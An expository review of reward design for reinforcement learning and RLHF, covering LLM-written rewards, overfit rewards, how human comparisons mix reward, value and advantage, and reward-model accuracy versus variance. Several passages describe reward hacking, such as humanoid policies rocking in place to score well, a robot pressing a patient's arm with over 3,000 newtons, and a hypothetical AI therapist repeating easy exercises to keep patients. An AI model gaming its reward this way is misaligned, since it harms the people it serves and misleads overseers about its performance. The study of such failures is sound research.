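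It did not work everywhere. In a task where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, a critic that chose a reward for each situation did well when the actor had an accurate model of the streets. It did badly when the actor had to learn the model, perhaps because the actor's behavior kept changing while the critic was learning about it. A critic that had to use one reward for all situations did poorly even when the actor had the accurate model.

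Weak mitigation can be enough in practice if the designer uses the reward long enough to justify the effort of searching for it. That depends on whether the reward still works when something about the learner changes.

### Rewards written by language models

Singh and colleagues searched by brute force, which is impractical for a complicated reward. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead evolved small programs that compute the reward, keeping and varying the most successful ones. In Hungry–Thirsty, the evolved programs did somewhat better than the brute-force winner, partly because they could use values between those on Singh and colleagues' list.

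Eureka (2023) replaced blind variation with a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one round on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward functions as code. Eureka trains a separate policy on each. In this round, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Eureka keeps the best reward, shows the language model how each part of it changed during training, and prompts it for revisions.

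Later systems changed parts of this loop. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner, and RF-Agent (2025) explores a tree of revisions. RDA (2026) has no access to the benchmark's score and uses a vision-language model to judge images of the policy in action. CARD (2025) checks before training whether a candidate reward ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones. This tests the reward as an estimate, whereas Eureka tests only the resulting policy.

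*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of these systems, giving each the same amount of policy training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the others consistently beat another. Eureka and CARD were among those others, but they differ in too many ways for this result to show which kind of test is better. The researchers also tried 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. One of the four was selecting rewards by how often the policy completes the task.

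Rewards from these systems typically far outperform human-written ones. The researchers hide the benchmark's human-written reward from the language model, so nothing in the procedure favors rewards that resemble it. Resemblance would be weak evidence of quality anyway. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, where the human-written reward is also used as the score, nine policies reached at least 75% of the target score for tasks such as walking and crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the robots flailing and judged all nine policies unnatural. Two hand-written programs scored about as well by hopping backward and by rocking in place.

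Another policy, which controlled a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Human ratings of whether a policy had done its job correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but weakly for patient care (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). These numbers are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, but a failure like rocking in place instead of walking is obvious without a large study.

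These failures concern U, the designer's objective in the formula. In the optimal reward problem, the designer doesn't need to give the agent an accurate reward, but only because the designer uses an accurate objective to choose among candidate rewards. If the objective is wrong, a better search finds rewards that serve the wrong objective better. The estimate view therefore still applies to the score used to evaluate policies, even where it fails for the reward used to train them.

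### Rewards fitted to one learner

People did this search by hand long before they used language models for it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers who train self-driving systems how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

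Booth and colleagues suspected that such rewards might suit only the learner used to tune them. They call a reward *overfit* if another reward does worse in the setup used for tuning but better across a wider range of setups. They tested 5,196 rewards in a version of Hungry–Thirsty, changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how much the resulting agents ate, and the rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated.

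Some of the changes Booth and colleagues tested were drastic. With a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest they tried, a reward six steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one, so it is not surprising that the learner needs different rewards. But the problem also appeared when experts chose their own setups. The team asked 30 experts to pick an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best agent they could, and 68% overfit their rewards to the algorithm and settings they had chosen.

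In a grid world with only four numbers to set, 53% of participants wrote a reward whose optimal behavior was not what they intended. Many had graded each situation separately and forgotten that the agent adds the grades up. Suppose a designer gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Each grade looks sensible, but the agent earns about 0.36 per step by staying beside the water and only about 0.13 by walking six steps to the food, eating until it is thirsty and walking back.

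Sorg and colleagues had found rewards that also worked well in a new environment. In a windy grid, an agent given the designer's own reward earned 0.034 per step, and one given the best reward for that grid earned 0.081. An agent given the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.078 in the grid without any adjustment. The two results are compatible because Sorg and colleagues moved the same agent to a new environment, whereas Booth and colleagues changed the learner. A penalty for entering places that the agent models badly should help in many environments, as long as the agent still models some places badly.

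Overfitting and the optimal reward problem thus both describe how the best reward depends on the agent learning from it. A designer who will train only one agent can take advantage of this, but it is a risk for one who expects to reuse the reward. In Sorg's fishing task, the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps kept the agent eating worms at a steady rate. An agent with the best reward for 26,000 steps started slowly but learned to fish, and it had overtaken the worm-eating agent by the end of its life. A designer who gave the agent this extra time but kept the old reward would therefore get worse results than one who changed the reward.

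In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has an expert redesign the reward repeatedly as the learner's policy changes. Such a reward is not a lasting record of what the designer wants, so the designer has to record the objective separately.

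## What do human judgments report: goals, prospects or advice?

Developers who can't write down their objective usually ask people to judge examples of behavior and treat the judgments as a record of the objective, but it is often unclear what those judgments report. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

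If Alice chose for enjoyment, her choice reports a goal. If she chose for her health, it reports a prospect, the good she expects to follow. If she were choosing for someone else, her choice might be advice, suited to what that person can cook or is likely to finish. Goals, prospects and advice correspond roughly to reward, value and advantage. A reward model could accurately estimate any of the three, so a defender of the estimate view has to say which one the model should estimate.

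### Three models of a comparison

People who help train robots or game-playing agents often compare short clips of behavior instead of finished tasks. Most researchers assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, even though the scrape lowers its partial return below that of the first.

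Two other models take account of what lies outside the clip. Marklund and Van Roy proposed *bootstrapped return* in 2024, which adds the value of the state in which the clip ends. Knox and colleagues proposed *regret*, which is how much return the actions in the clip gave up compared with the best available actions. Without discounting or chance,

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

bootstrapped return = partial return + V*(last state)

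regret = V*(first state) − bootstrapped return,

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. Each model puts the difference between two clips into the same sigmoid function as the Bradley–Terry model, with lower regret counting as better.

Judging two clips by goals, prospects or advice can lead to three different answers about which is better. Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it starts nine steps from the goal and takes two steps toward it. In clip B, it starts three steps from the goal and takes two steps away from it.

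| | Clip A (from 9 steps away to 7) | Clip B (from 3 steps away to 5) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Bootstrapped return | −9 | −7 | B, 88% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | A, 98% |

Clip B ends in the better position, while clip A shows the better walking. Someone asked which clip is "better" could reasonably mean either.

If both clips start in the same state, bootstrapped return and regret predict the same choices, because V*(first state) is the same for both clips. If both clips also run until the task ends, all three models agree, because no reward remains. The choice of model therefore doesn't matter when people compare two complete answers to one prompt and nothing further depends on the answer, but it does matter for conversations and for agents that act over many steps.

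The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 once in every thousand draws. A clip in which the buyer wins has a partial return of 998. Its regret is 1, because Knox and colleagues judge a decision by its average result, and buying the ticket loses 1 on average. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also lists a model based on the change in expected return, which would give the buyer full credit for the lucky win.

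According to that paper, both regret and the change in expected return fit a set of human comparisons better than partial return does. The comparisons came from a task with no randomness, where the two measures are equal, so the data can't show whether people favor good decisions or lucky outcomes. The regret model also led to policies that served people's interests better than those from the partial return model.

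Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on partial return may not be, for example when each clip lasts a single step. But the regret model assumes that people recognize the best action when they see it, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

### Training a dog with treats

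People can also grade single actions, as they do when they train a dog. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog was supposed to follow a path from the bottom left corner up to the top row and along it to a house in the top right corner, staying off the four garden tiles. Participants graded 24 separate steps, each taken by a different dog, on a scale from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1).

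Most participants rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. In one six-step loop, the dog walks up the path, turns right at the top and comes back down through the garden to where it started. The total feedback for this loop averaged +1.20 across participants and was positive for 36 of the 39. A standard reinforcement learner would therefore learn to keep walking in circles.

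Most participants did not seem to think the punishments in the garden would deter a dog. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 of the 39 said it would.

The researchers describe this feedback as communication. In their view, a treat means "that was the right step", and the teacher expects the dog to work out the desired behavior from such messages. If treats were instead an incentive, the teacher would have to make sure that the dog could not get more of them by going in circles. A program can learn from messages with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each behavior the teacher might want, and raises the probability of those that would explain the praise and scolding so far. Such a program would interpret a treat on every lap as the same message repeated.

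Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this account with virtual dogs that really learned. Each of 180 participants taught a dog controlled by one of six algorithms. Two interpreted feedback as messages, and four maximized its sum. Participants taught all six kinds to stay on the path, but they could not teach the whole task to any of the reward-maximizing dogs, which collected treats along the path without going into the house.

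Those dogs were capable of learning the task. In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished any step backward or into the garden successfully taught all six algorithms. The human teachers had ten rounds to notice the problem, but they did not reduce the rewards along the path any more for the reward-maximizing dogs than for the dogs that interpreted feedback as messages. They gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. Two other versions of the experiment, one with dogs that never explored at random and one with virtual preschool children, gave similar results overall.

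This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design incentives for a reward maximizer, but weaker evidence for the particular messages the researchers propose. In the first experiment, 15 participants graded steps as right or wrong in the expected way. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which fits neither account well. Ho and colleagues suggest these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson.

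People seem to expect others to interpret punishment as a message too. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to be as effective as harmful ones.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, each participant trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of the feedback. Praise for the same correct steps fell as the dog got better. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven consecutive days, the average feedback for a correct step along the path had fallen to about 0.43, and the total feedback over the six-step loop was no longer distinguishable from zero.

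One explanation is that people grade an action against what the learner usually does. COACH, a learning algorithm from 2017, treats human feedback this way, as an action's advantage over the learner's current policy. Suppose the right step is worth 2 more than the wrong one. If the dog takes the right step half the time, that step is worth 1 more than the dog's average behavior, so its advantage is 1. The advantage falls to 0.2 when the dog takes the right step 90% of the time, and to zero when it always does. Participants' praise also fell as the dog improved, but it stayed well above zero, so the model explains the trend better than the amounts.

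If feedback works this way, the same step gets different grades at different stages of training. A developer who pools grades from all the stages would not be estimating one fixed function, no matter how many grades they collect.

People's judgments can also depend on what they believe the learner can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. Someone who expects the trained car to drive imperfectly should recommend the inland road, even after watching a clip of the car handling the cliff road well.

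To test whether people reason like this, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

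The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers also analyzed only answers that participants reported being extremely confident in, which came from 138 of the 259 participants. The crash video may simply have reminded people that driving is dangerous, but participants who saw it also wrote more critical comments about the car's skills.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent near a cliff, varying how often it acted at random and how often the labeler assumed it did. When the agent acted at random half the time, a labeler who knew this produced a policy with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a labeler who assumed a perfect agent. But when the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, assuming a perfect agent led to a higher return than knowing the true rate (3.11 against 1.47).

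Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose resulting labels produce the best policy. This applies the incentive view's standard to the labeler instead of the reward. They also describe the ideal as an accurate belief about the agent, but the result for the slightly random agent suggests that an accurate belief does not always produce the best policy.

A preference for the inland road is good advice for a clumsy car, but it is misleading as a report of what people want from a trip because it suggests that they like long drives. It also goes out of date when the car improves, like the rewards in the previous section that suited only one learner.

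### When value passes for reward

Marklund and colleagues show how badly a policy can do when it is trained on prospects as though they were goals. Their example has three states with rewards of 0, −1 and M, where M is large. The states could describe a researcher who lives on grants. On most days she waits for a call for applications and receives a reward of 0. Each day, a call opens with a small probability ε. She then spends a day writing an application, for a reward of −1. If she submits it, she receives a grant worth M the next day and goes back to waiting. She can also keep revising, for a reward of −1 each day.

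Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. If she always submits, a round takes 102 days on average: 100 waiting, one writing and one receiving the grant. She earns 99 per round, or 0.97 per day. If she revises forever, she earns −1 per day, the worst possible average.

Suppose a reward model is correct except that it gives a day of writing a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the grant. Revising forever then earns 5 per day, while submitting earns 5 + 100 per round, or only about 1.03 per day because of the long wait that follows, so the best policy is to keep revising. The same is true for any daily writing reward above 0.99, which is just under 1% of the reward for the grant. A better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner, as with the bicycle that rode in circles.

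The error in this reward arises naturally because writing, though unpleasant, means the long wait is over, which is a very good position to be in. For a task that never ends, Marklund and colleagues define value as the total amount by which future rewards exceed their long-run average. With the value of waiting set to 0, writing has a value of 97.06 and receiving the grant has a value of 99.03.

They say that a reward model *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

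(1 − β) · reward + β · value.

With these numbers, the trap appears once β is just over 2%. Their first theorem generalizes this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best policy under the learned reward the worst one under the true reward. The theorem doesn't imply that slight conflation is harmful in most environments. Marklund and colleagues say an environment is vulnerable when the rewarding state is hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state on the way there is easy to stay in.

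Their second theorem shows how ordinary preference learning produces such a reward. Suppose Alice compares two single steps from the same state s, one leading to x and the other to y. If she judges by bootstrapped return, the reward of s counts equally for both, so her choice depends only on V*(x) − V*(y). The standard method assumes it depends on r(x) − r(y). Given enough comparisons to link all the states, the method therefore learns a "reward" equal to V* plus a constant. With ε at 0.01, this complete conflation traps the researcher whenever the grant is worth more than about 1.01, barely more than the penalty for writing. Marklund and colleagues add that comparisons of longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value, which they also expect to be harmful.

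Alice makes no systematic mistake in this process. When asked whether the researcher should submit or revise again, she compares 99.03 with 97.06 and chooses submitting 88% of the time. The reward model predicts this percentage exactly and would do equally well on any held-out comparison of the same kind, but the policy that maximizes the model's scores never submits.

A defender of the estimate view can reply that the model is an excellent estimate of value and that the developer has mislabeled it. This seems right, because the same scores produce the best policy if the researcher picks the action that leads to the state with the highest score. She then submits every time. She goes wrong when she instead adds up the scores from each day, treating each one as a separate reward.

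Evidence from trained systems is limited. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top instead of going on.

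Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of expert sessions might score the one-minute exercise highly. Since a cured patient stops coming, a therapist that maximized the total score might repeat the easy exercise indefinitely. A developer would surely notice and correct this, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step.

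### Why advantage does less harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) finds that a similar confusion can do less harm. If people compare clips by regret but the developer assumes they compare them by partial return, the model learns each action's advantage relative to the best action. If those advantages are accurate, using them as rewards still gives the right optimal policy.

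The reason is a line of algebra. Leaving out chance, the advantage of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

The last two terms are a potential-based shaping bonus with V* as the potential, so they don't change the optimal policies. Using V* itself as the reward omits the subtraction, so the agent receives V* again for every step it spends in a good position, whereas the shaping bonus rewards only changes in position.

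The grant example shows the difference. The task never ends and its rewards are not discounted, so the advantages below are calculated from rewards relative to their long-run average of 0.97.

| | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, ready to apply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing, then revising again | −1 | 97.06 | −1.97 |
| Writing, then submitting | −1 | 97.06 | 0 |
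| Receiving the grant | 100 | 99.03 | 0 |
| Daily average if she revises forever | −1 | 97.06 | −1.97 |
| Daily average if she always submits | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0 |

Knox and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't use shaping. No action is better than the best one, so no advantage is above zero, and every state has at least one action with an advantage of exactly zero. When advantages serve as rewards, the highest possible total reward from any state is therefore zero, and an agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor.

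The best action is already the one with the highest advantage, so maximizing long-run totals of advantages wastes computation. But using advantages as rewards does make learning easier. In 100 randomly generated grid tasks, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

Estimated advantages are less safe than exact ones, because comparisons don't determine a zero point. Suppose every score is 0.5 too high. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest-scoring action, but an agent that adds up the scores may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If every score is too low, the second agent may rush to finish a task that it ought to continue. Knox and colleagues compared picking the highest score with adding up the scores in 1,080 runs. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best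 loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

Knox and colleagues partly remedy this problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, where every further step has a reward of zero. These clips bring the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. The researchers still warn against relying on the partial return model, because errors in the zero point often bias an agent toward ending a task or avoiding its end.

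The dog trainers' feedback has the same fault. Exact advantages could never add up to more than zero around a loop, but the trainers' grades added up to 1.20 over six steps, as if each grade were at least 0.2 too high. Subtracting 0.2 from every grade would bring the average total for that loop to zero. Subtracting a constant can't fix value used as reward, because revising forever remains the best policy in the table when the same amount is taken off every day.

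### One set of answers, two rewards

It might seem that the harm depends on whether people judge by bootstrapped return or by regret. But for two clips that start in the same state, the two models predict exactly the same choices. Alice's answers in the second theorem of Marklund and colleagues are therefore also what a person who judges by regret would give. Rearranging the formula for the advantage, without discounting, shows how one set of answers can fit two such different rewards:

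V*(s′) = A*(s, a) + [V*(s) − r(s, a)].

In their example, the reward depends only on the current state, so the part in brackets is the same for every action available there and cancels when someone compares two actions from that state. Such comparisons determine the differences between actions within a state, but they leave a separate constant undetermined for each state. Depending on these constants, the result is either a harmless advantage or the trap. Comparing clips that start in different states could determine the constants, if people judge those clips by regret.

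Language model developers normally collect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which leave the constants undetermined. This does no harm as long as developers also treat each response as a separate task, as Knox and colleagues report for the systems they discuss, including ChatGPT. The code is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages. If they are rewards, treating each turn separately looks hard to justify, since a good response now may lead to a worse conversation later. If they are advantages, people have already taken the later turns into account, and picking the highest-scoring response is the correct way to use the scores.

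The open constants matter when a developer adds up scores over a whole conversation or over the many steps of an agent's task. The policy's responses influence which prompts come next, so it can raise its total score by steering toward prompts where scores are high, whether or not the user is better off there. Nobody chose these constants, which depend on how the reward model generalizes from one prompt to another. A developer could avoid the problem by having people compare complete conversations that start from the same prompt, where all three models of human judgment agree, but each judgment would take much longer and carry less information about which response made the difference.

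## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses that were not in its training data. They measure its *ranking accuracy*, or accuracy for short, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Random guessing gets about 50%. Public leaderboards rank reward models by accuracy, and a developer may simply download the top one.

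A policy trained on the more accurate of two reward models is often no better, and sometimes worse, even though choosing the more accurate model seems sensible if we treat reward as an estimate of preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically one way this can happen.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give responses A, B and C to a prompt, and people prefer A to B and B to C. One reward model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, and another scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, but they differ in *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that this policy produces:

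reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − average score)²].

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Here it is about 0.17 for the first model and 0.00007 for the second.

Variance matters because of how policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO change a policy. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training changes the number for response y at the rate

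π(y) · (r(y) − average score).

For response A, this is 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17 with the first reward model and 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.003 with the second. The second model moves the policy in the right direction, but at a fiftieth of the speed.

Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would make the two models equivalent in this example. In real training, the algorithm estimates the rates from a limited sample of responses, so multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in those estimates. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change the trends they observed. They also put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so that variance reflects how well a model separates a policy's responses rather than the units of its scores.

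Their first theorem concerns the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This time is at least a constant times

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the starting policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, and the actual time may grow faster. The theorem covers the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the objective nearly flat at the starting point. That alone would not prove that learning is slow, because the slope might quickly become steeper. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the slope, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly.

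Two further theorems, proved for policies with a separate parameter for each response, show that a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, because it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. A very inaccurate model can work quickly if it scores one good response far above all the others, even if it puts the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, such a model may rank only 0.2% of the pairs correctly.

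The theorem shows that accuracy alone can't identify a good reward model. It doesn't offer a practical way to build the inaccurate model it describes, because doing so requires already knowing a good response. Razin and colleagues add that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies efficiently and others don't.

The remaining theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a certain good response, and another only to a different good response. A policy that sometimes writes the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse may be true for another policy.

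### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses rather than responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping the scores in the same order.

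| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% of prompts | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% of prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% of prompts | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% of prompts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
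| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the compressed reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

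These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative ones are partly due to including a model with perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise and fall together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The evidence that accuracy isn't enough comes from the compressed reward and from the true reward, which was less effective than a learned model in the first couple of passes.

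The result for the true reward is stronger evidence against the estimate view than the result for the compressed reward, because no estimate can be more accurate than the true reward. The compressed reward could be called inaccurate, since it ranks the responses correctly but doesn't preserve how much better one is than another. The true-reward result is an example of the optimal reward problem in which the agent's limitation is a short training run.

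The advantage of the less accurate models did not last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and in some cases fell. Policies trained on more accurate models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Accuracy thus protects against later decline, while variance determines how fast the policy moves at first. Early speed matters more because developers often run this stage for only a few passes.

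A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. For every policy, the reward model with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward model can speed up learning for a reason other than variance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, traces slow learning to responses that are fairly good and very common.

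In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time, and many different bad responses the other 69%. The average reward is then −0.44. The formula for the rate of change gives 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best response becomes rarer at first. By the time the mediocre response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy has little left to learn from.

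If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre response no longer gains probability, and the best one becomes more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that have nothing in common. When the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to give the mediocre response may also make the best one more likely, so the error may bring no benefit.

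Other errors have little effect on the policy. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, it will generally become rarer whether its score is slightly too high or far too low. Errors on responses the policy almost never produces also matter little, at least until training makes those responses more common.

The researchers also tested partial credit, which had favored the brute-force program in the coding example. They asked a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving 0.5 for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both allowed it to learn both. In other cases partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the difference in difficulty isn't enough to determine which reward to use.

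### What benchmarks predict

In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so their variance has no effect. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, since it picks the best of the n responses. If this theory is right, accuracy should predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than it predicts the results of training.

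In most of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of their chosen responses on these tests.

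They then trained a policy, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the original RLHF recipe. Very weak reward models did worse than the others, but above a benchmark score of about 50, a higher score made little difference. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all raised the policy's average test score from 54.1 to roughly 60.

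Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They started from a different base model than the policy, or were trained on different prompts than the PPO stage used. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model. The result agrees with the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, although the experiment doesn't show that variance was the cause.

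Accuracy was a weak guide to training in other comparisons too. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, reported that among the best reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They proposed a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the response people rejected scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative.

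Some newer benchmarks predict policy performance better, by their own measurements. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than competing benchmarks have. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict, and gives credit only if the verdict is correct and the reasons are sound. On one dataset, this stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy. But the verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and differences that small could hardly predict much.

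### What selection does to errors

Choosing the highest-scoring response itself causes a problem, even in best-of-n sampling. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about as many as the more accurate learned models in the table above.

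Selecting the highest-scoring of 100 responses yields an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only about 1.8. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, which gives 3.5. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the winning score.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The reward model is unbiased in that its errors average zero over all responses, but they don't average zero over the winners. If the assumptions hold, halving every score makes the winner's score equal to its expected quality. This gives the developer a more accurate estimate, but the user doesn't get a better answer because the same response still wins. A perfect reward model would have chosen a response with a quality of 2.5.

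Selecting from more responses does no harm under these assumptions. With 1,000 responses, the top one scores 4.6 and has a true quality of 2.3. But suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 6 despite a true quality of −2.

| Responses to choose from | Winner's true quality without the flaw | Winner's score with the flaw | Winner's true quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
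| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.5 | −0.4 |

The flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 74.9%, which no ordinary test would detect. It makes almost no difference when selecting from ten responses. With 1,000, at least one flawed response is present 63% of the time, and when present, one is nearly always selected. Halving the scores no longer helps, because a score of 5.5 becomes 2.7 while the true quality is below zero. Halving was the right correction for the responses the policy usually writes, but the reward model's errors are different among the responses that selection favors.

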